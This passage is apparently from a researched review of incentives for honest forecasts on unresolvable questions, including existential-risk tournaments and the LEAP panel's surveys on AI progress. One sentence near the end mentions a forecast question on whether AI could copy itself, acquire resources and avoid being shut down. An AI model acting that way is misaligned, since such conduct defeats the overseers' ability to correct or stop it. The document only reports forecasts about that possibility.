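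The forecasts without a policy change are easier to check. The pooled median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 the forecasters expected about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had already died that year by the end of September. The forecasters had given about a one-in-four chance to a 2020 toll at least as high as the actual one, so the first error alone doesn't show that they forecast badly. There was also no comparison group, and other projections at the time were similar, so forecasters rewarded by Brier score might have made the same errors. But neither the agreement between the teams nor their bonuses indicated that both forecasts were too low.

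In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who replied said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven admitted they sometimes hadn't, and put the average gap between report and belief at 15%. They gave various explanations, and herding is only one possible reason. If the figures are accurate, most respondents resisted the incentive to misreport. But these were volunteers with reputations for accuracy, and people who take less pride in their records might misreport more.

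### Tests of the truth serum and other methods

Most experiments on the Bayesian truth serum tested the effect of simply telling participants that they would earn the most by being honest, because the formula is hard to explain. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and notes that it would work equally well if no formula existed. It does seem to work. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments (2013), people who had to hand over real money gave 44% of their earnings to charity, while people asked a hypothetical question said they would give 77%. A third group, told that honesty would pay, said 47%. Only one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments left out this message and relied on showing people their scores. Its participants became more accurate over time, which is some evidence that the formula itself works.

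A study of long-range energy prices suggests that the scoring method's assumptions may fail for real forecasts. Experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25% or by more than 50% would have received high scores, but those who predicted a rise of 26–50% would have received negative scores. Lehmann argues that a middle forecast can't sensibly be worse than the forecasts on both sides of it.

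The review's best evidence that these incentives induce effort comes from peer betting, in which people bet on each other's answers. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) asked participants to guess which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the right one. Participants could draw a marble from the right box as a clue, but only by doing an extra task for no pay. Those who bet on their peers' answers did more of these tasks than people on a flat fee, but fewer than people who bet on the right answer. Doing the tasks made their guesses more accurate. The researchers had explained the payments in full and never suggested that honesty was the best strategy.

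Proxy scoring has also done well on unlikely events, where outcomes give little feedback because the events almost never happen. Lehmann, Atanasov, Consigny and colleagues found in *Improving Low-Probability Judgments* (2025) that proxy scoring made forecasts more accurate than asking for them without a reward, and about as accurate as Brier scoring did.

Lehmann nevertheless concludes that nobody should yet rely on any of these methods in science, policy or business. The evidence is thin, and in at least six of the reviewed studies the participants did barely better than random guessing, so they had little knowledge for better incentives to bring out. Many studies also paid only the top scorers, which gives people a reason to gamble on unusual answers. Lehmann judges a new method by whether it beats simply asking people what they think. Brier scoring is the wrong standard because it can't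 be used on the questions these methods are meant for.

### Using agreement to find good forecasters

Even if organisers don't pay people by intersubjective scores, they can use the scores to decide whom to listen to. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a study in which 175 people forecast 11 events in politics, economics and public health. Forecasters who were closer to the consensus tended to have better Brier scores (a correlation of 0.66). When the researchers measured closeness on some questions and accuracy on the others, the correlation was 0.44. Several estimates of how well past accuracy predicts later accuracy fall in a similar range, from about 0.3 to 0.75. Closeness to the consensus was slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than excellent ones, perhaps because the best forecasters sometimes have good reasons to disagree with the crowd.

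Organisers can combine outcome-based scores with proxy scores. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023) gave forecasters Brier scores on resolved questions and proxy scores on unresolved ones. In two past tournaments, this combined score predicted forecasters' final accuracy better than their track records alone. The advantage shrank as more questions resolved, so the method is most useful early in a tournament. In one of the tournaments, however, proxy scores alone predicted accuracy only weakly.

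As Lehmann points out, such studies can't show whether an incentive works, and neither can the test by Witkowski and colleagues. If organisers announced that they would promote whoever came closest to the consensus, forecasters could get ahead by copying the consensus, and the correlation might disappear.

### Manipulation in self-resolving markets

Early experiments found little herding in self-resolving markets, which pay by their own closing price, even though such markets seem especially open to it. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams argue that the question is the only thing all the traders can see, so they will take it at face value and bet on what they believe. In their laboratory experiment, people traded much as they would in an ordinary market. In a 2020 randomised trial by Ahlstrom-Vij, traders each privately saw some draws from an urn and then estimated its share of black balls. The self-resolving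 markets were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

But the traders used play money in a session of about ten minutes, and few passed a test of whether they understood the rules. Lehmann suspects that many didn't notice how the two kinds of market differed. In a smaller experiment with 78 people, Slamka and colleagues (2012) found that three self-resolving designs did slightly worse than an ordinary market. This is weak evidence, because none of the three beat chance on yes-or-no questions.

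None of these experiments included a trader trying to manipulate the price. If someone pushes an ordinary market from 20% to 60% without good reason, other traders can profit by betting against her, because payouts depend on the real outcome. But in a market that pays by its closing price, they lose money if she holds the price at 60% until the end. They may do better to follow her, which helps the manipulation succeed.

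The design by Srinivasan and colleagues reduces this danger by closing the market at a random moment. If 5 of 100 traders are manipulators and each trader is equally likely to be last, there is a 5% chance that a manipulator will set the final forecast. A manipulator can raise that chance by entering under many names, unless there are enough honest traders to make this expensive. Those traders also need a reason to stay honest. Even a small chance that the real outcome will settle the market provides one, but there is no such chance when a question can never resolve.

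## What happened when these methods were applied to long-range AI questions?

In 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed that tournaments on existential risk use intersubjective scores alongside ordinary ones. Organisers would pair each question that takes years to resolve with a second question about another team's median forecast. The researchers expected quick feedback to make forecasters feel more accountable, so they thought accuracy would decline more slowly over longer time horizons when forecasters predict each other, but they had no data on this yet.

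### Judging questions and explanations

The proposal also asks forecasters to judge which short-term questions would be most informative about long-term risks. A team draws a tree of events leading to a final outcome, such as a catastrophe caused by AI by 2070. In one illustrative tree, the first branch is whether AI will score above 70% on APPS, a set of programming problems, by 2030. Forecasters see a 45% chance that global economic growth will exceed 15% a year by 2045 if AI reaches that score, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. In a deliberately bad tree, the first branch is whether the Red Sox win the World Series, and the chance of such growth is 15% either way.

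To compare questions, a panel of superforecasters makes forecasts for each branch, and the organisers calculate

evidence ratio = |average forecast if yes − average forecast if no| / (ε + average spread of forecasts within each branch),

where the spread is the standard deviation and ε is a small constant. If the spread is 10 percentage points, the programming question has a ratio of about 3.5 and the baseball question has a ratio of zero. A high ratio means that forecasters expect the answer to change their minds and agree about how. They could still be wrong. If everyone on the panel overestimates how much programming ability matters for growth, the question will get a high ratio anyway.

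Explanations would earn points by making readers' forecasts more accurate. Suppose an explanation persuades a reader to raise her forecast from 30% to 50%. If the event happens, her squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.25, and the explanation earns 0.24. If it doesn't happen, her error rises from 0.09 to 0.25, and the explanation loses 0.16. Persuasive explanations that mislead readers therefore lose points, but only on questions that resolve. For an explanation of why AI will or won't cause a catastrophe by 2070, organisers can measure only whether other forecasters found it convincing.

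### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, tried some of these ideas from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and existential risk in general. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at other teams' forecasts.

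In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explained how the organisers paid participants. For short-run questions, they set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. For the long-run questions about existential risk, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The organisers paid only for the accuracy of the predictions about these two groups, but they mainly reported participants' own forecasts.

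This design removes the financial reason to herd. A forecaster who believes 20% and expects the panel to say 8% can report both numbers. But she earns nothing for getting the 20% right. The reported forecasts therefore depend on how much participants cared about accuracy and on whatever they learned while working on the paid predictions.

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The organisers defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Both groups gave about 0.004% for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, for which there is a long record, so the experts weren't simply more alarmed about everything. Karger describes the experts as a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project. Of these, 51% still dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

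Four months of discussion changed few minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk from every source. Among the fifth of superforecasters with the best intersubjective scores, the median estimate of the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters.

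Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Their own forecasts were unusually extreme over the long run but not over the short run. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of an embarrassing result.

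The sceptics may have scored better for reasons other than understanding the subject better. Suppose all participants assume that others share their view, and the organisers measure errors in percentage points. If the true median estimate is 0.38%, someone who believes 0.01% will miss it by less than half a point, while someone who believes 20% will miss it by almost 20 points. The lower estimates get better scores because most people gave low estimates, and this would happen even if AI really did have a 20% chance of causing extinction and most participants had failed to notice.

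Participants also knew different people, which may have affected their scores. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with each other. Both groups predicted experts about equally well. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI. Someone with many worried colleagues may overestimate how worried strangers are, but that mistake is weak evidence about whether her colleagues are right to worry.

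A question's wording can also shift everyone's answers together. When the Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million. One of the Institute's staff expected superforecasters and experts to be less affected by the wording. But intersubjective scores wouldn't reveal such a bias if everyone shared it.

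### What the first outcomes revealed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, so the organisers could compare some of the forecasts with events. Four of these questions concerned AI's performance on MATH (a set of mathematics questions), MMLU (general-knowledge questions), QuALITY (a reading test) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI achieved.

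| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The four results in the table aren't independent, because language models improved faster than expected and this raised scores on all the tests. They are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, so we can't multiply the probabilities and conclude that the experts gave this combination about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

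The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual participants did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about rare events or slow trends.

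The organisers also could not use accuracy on these short-run questions to decide whom to believe about the next century. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, so neither the people most worried about AI nor those least worried had shown themselves to be worse forecasters.

This comparison is also a rough check on whether intersubjective scores predict accuracy. Superforecasters had been better than experts at predicting what others would say, but their forecasts of actual events were no more accurate, and on AI they were less accurate. Because this compares only two groups, a stronger test would check whether, within each group, the people with the best intersubjective scores in 2022 were also the most accurate by 2025.

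More short-run results may not settle the argument about AI either. In a later project, Karger and others brought together 22 people. Some gave AI a 25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the others gave it 0.1%. They looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would bring the two sides closer. According to Karger's interview with Rodriguez and Harris, the best question they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

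One question was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance, so the expected increase was less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The evidence ratio can miss this because its formula doesn't include the probability of each branch, though Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock advise teams to look for events that are reasonably likely as well as informative.

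### Predicting a vote on AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 as a three-year project to survey AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month. Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then predict what share of panelists will choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. On average, experts predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario.

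The Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress in the white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) and the launch post *Introducing LEAP*. Yarrow Bouchard and titotal objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability, since a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. The Institute then corrected both texts to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

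As in titotal's example of the 57 panelists, an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should predict that more than 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" if she doubts the panel's judgment. If she expects 85% of panelists to choose it when rapid progress happens and 20% when it doesn't, she should predict 35%. An expert with the same view of the panel who predicts 23% must think the chance of rapid progress is only about 5%.

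| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share if the chance is 23% | Chance implied by an expected share of 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% | 23% |
| 95% | 5% | 26% | 20% |
| 85% | 20% | 35% | 5% |

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP uses squared error, so the expert does best to predict the expected share, 35%. If it used the absolute difference between forecast and result, she would do best to predict 20%, because she thinks there is a 77% chance the share will be exactly that.

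Few people would work this out during a long survey. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said afterwards that he had misread it. Some respondents probably gave the chance of rapid progress, others gave the chance that most panelists would choose "rapid", and others gave the share they were asked for. Correcting the report's wording can't show which respondents gave which answer.

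The researchers defended the vote as a way to score forecasts even if people disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Such disagreement seems likely, since some respondents in 2025 thought the slow scenario had already been achieved, while Bouchard thought it was too ambitious for 2030. This disagreement also makes the share of votes for a scenario harder to interpret as a probability, because if panelists read the scenarios differently, many will choose "rapid" even when others are sure it hasn't happened.

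Karger also argued that predicting the panel is useful when a forecaster has fixed opinions. If a forecaster named Bob will call progress rapid whatever happens, asking him what his peers will say is more informative. titotal replied that a single number combines Bob's view of AI with his view of his peers. A prediction of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel completely and thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance, or from someone who thinks panelists choose at random. He proposed asking for the probability directly, then asking a second question about the panel that can be scored. The 2022 tournament had already collected forecasters' own beliefs and their predictions about others separately.

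One of the researchers cited proxy scoring to justify reporting the shares as probabilities. But this justification holds only if the proxy's mean equals the true probability, and in the example the expected share is 35% while the probability is 23%.

Karger is right that this was one question out of 18 and that the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. But the probability of rapid progress matters for interpreting later LEAP surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026, experts gave a median 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The overall risk depends on how likely rapid progress is. If we treat all other futures as slow, a 23% chance of rapid progress gives an overall risk of about 3.8%,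 while a 5% chance gives about 2.4%.

The expected benefits also depend on how fast AI progresses. In the next survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. A government planning its health spending can't average these two forecasts without a probability for each scenario.

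### A future majority as the judge

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The organisers defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

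In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that no majority agrees before 2100, so someone who held both of the median expert's views would put the chance of a majority by 2050 at 40%.

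Asking about a majority reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If 264 panelists each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly saying that AGI exists, about 20% would say so, but almost never a majority. In practice their mistakes won't be independent, because they will read the same definition and much of the same news. Even so, a panel is less vulnerable to one person's peculiar views than a single judge is. One question in the 2022 tournament relied on a single judge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that he would say by 2030 that AGI exists.

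A panel in 2050 will have seen whether AI can do the work, so unlike present peers, it can expose an error that all of today's forecasters share. But forecasters must wait decades for a reward, which is the problem that intersubjective scoring was supposed to solve. The panel may also change, because LEAP is planned to last three years. The organisers will have to bring its members back even for the 2030 vote, and many will have retired or died by 2050.

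Organisers could shorten the wait by asking forecasters to predict how the panel's views will change over the next year. LEAP has already repeated one question after nine months. It asked how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. If the organisers had paid people in 2025 to predict the 2026 answers, they could have scored those predictions by now.

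If panelists use their evidence well, nobody with the same evidence should be able to predict how their forecasts will change. To predict a change, a forecaster would need to know something the panel had not yet learned, or notice a bias that events would soon correct. Under reciprocal scoring, she would lose money by reporting such an insight if the other team lacked it, while here she could profit from it, but only if the panel moved toward her view within the year.
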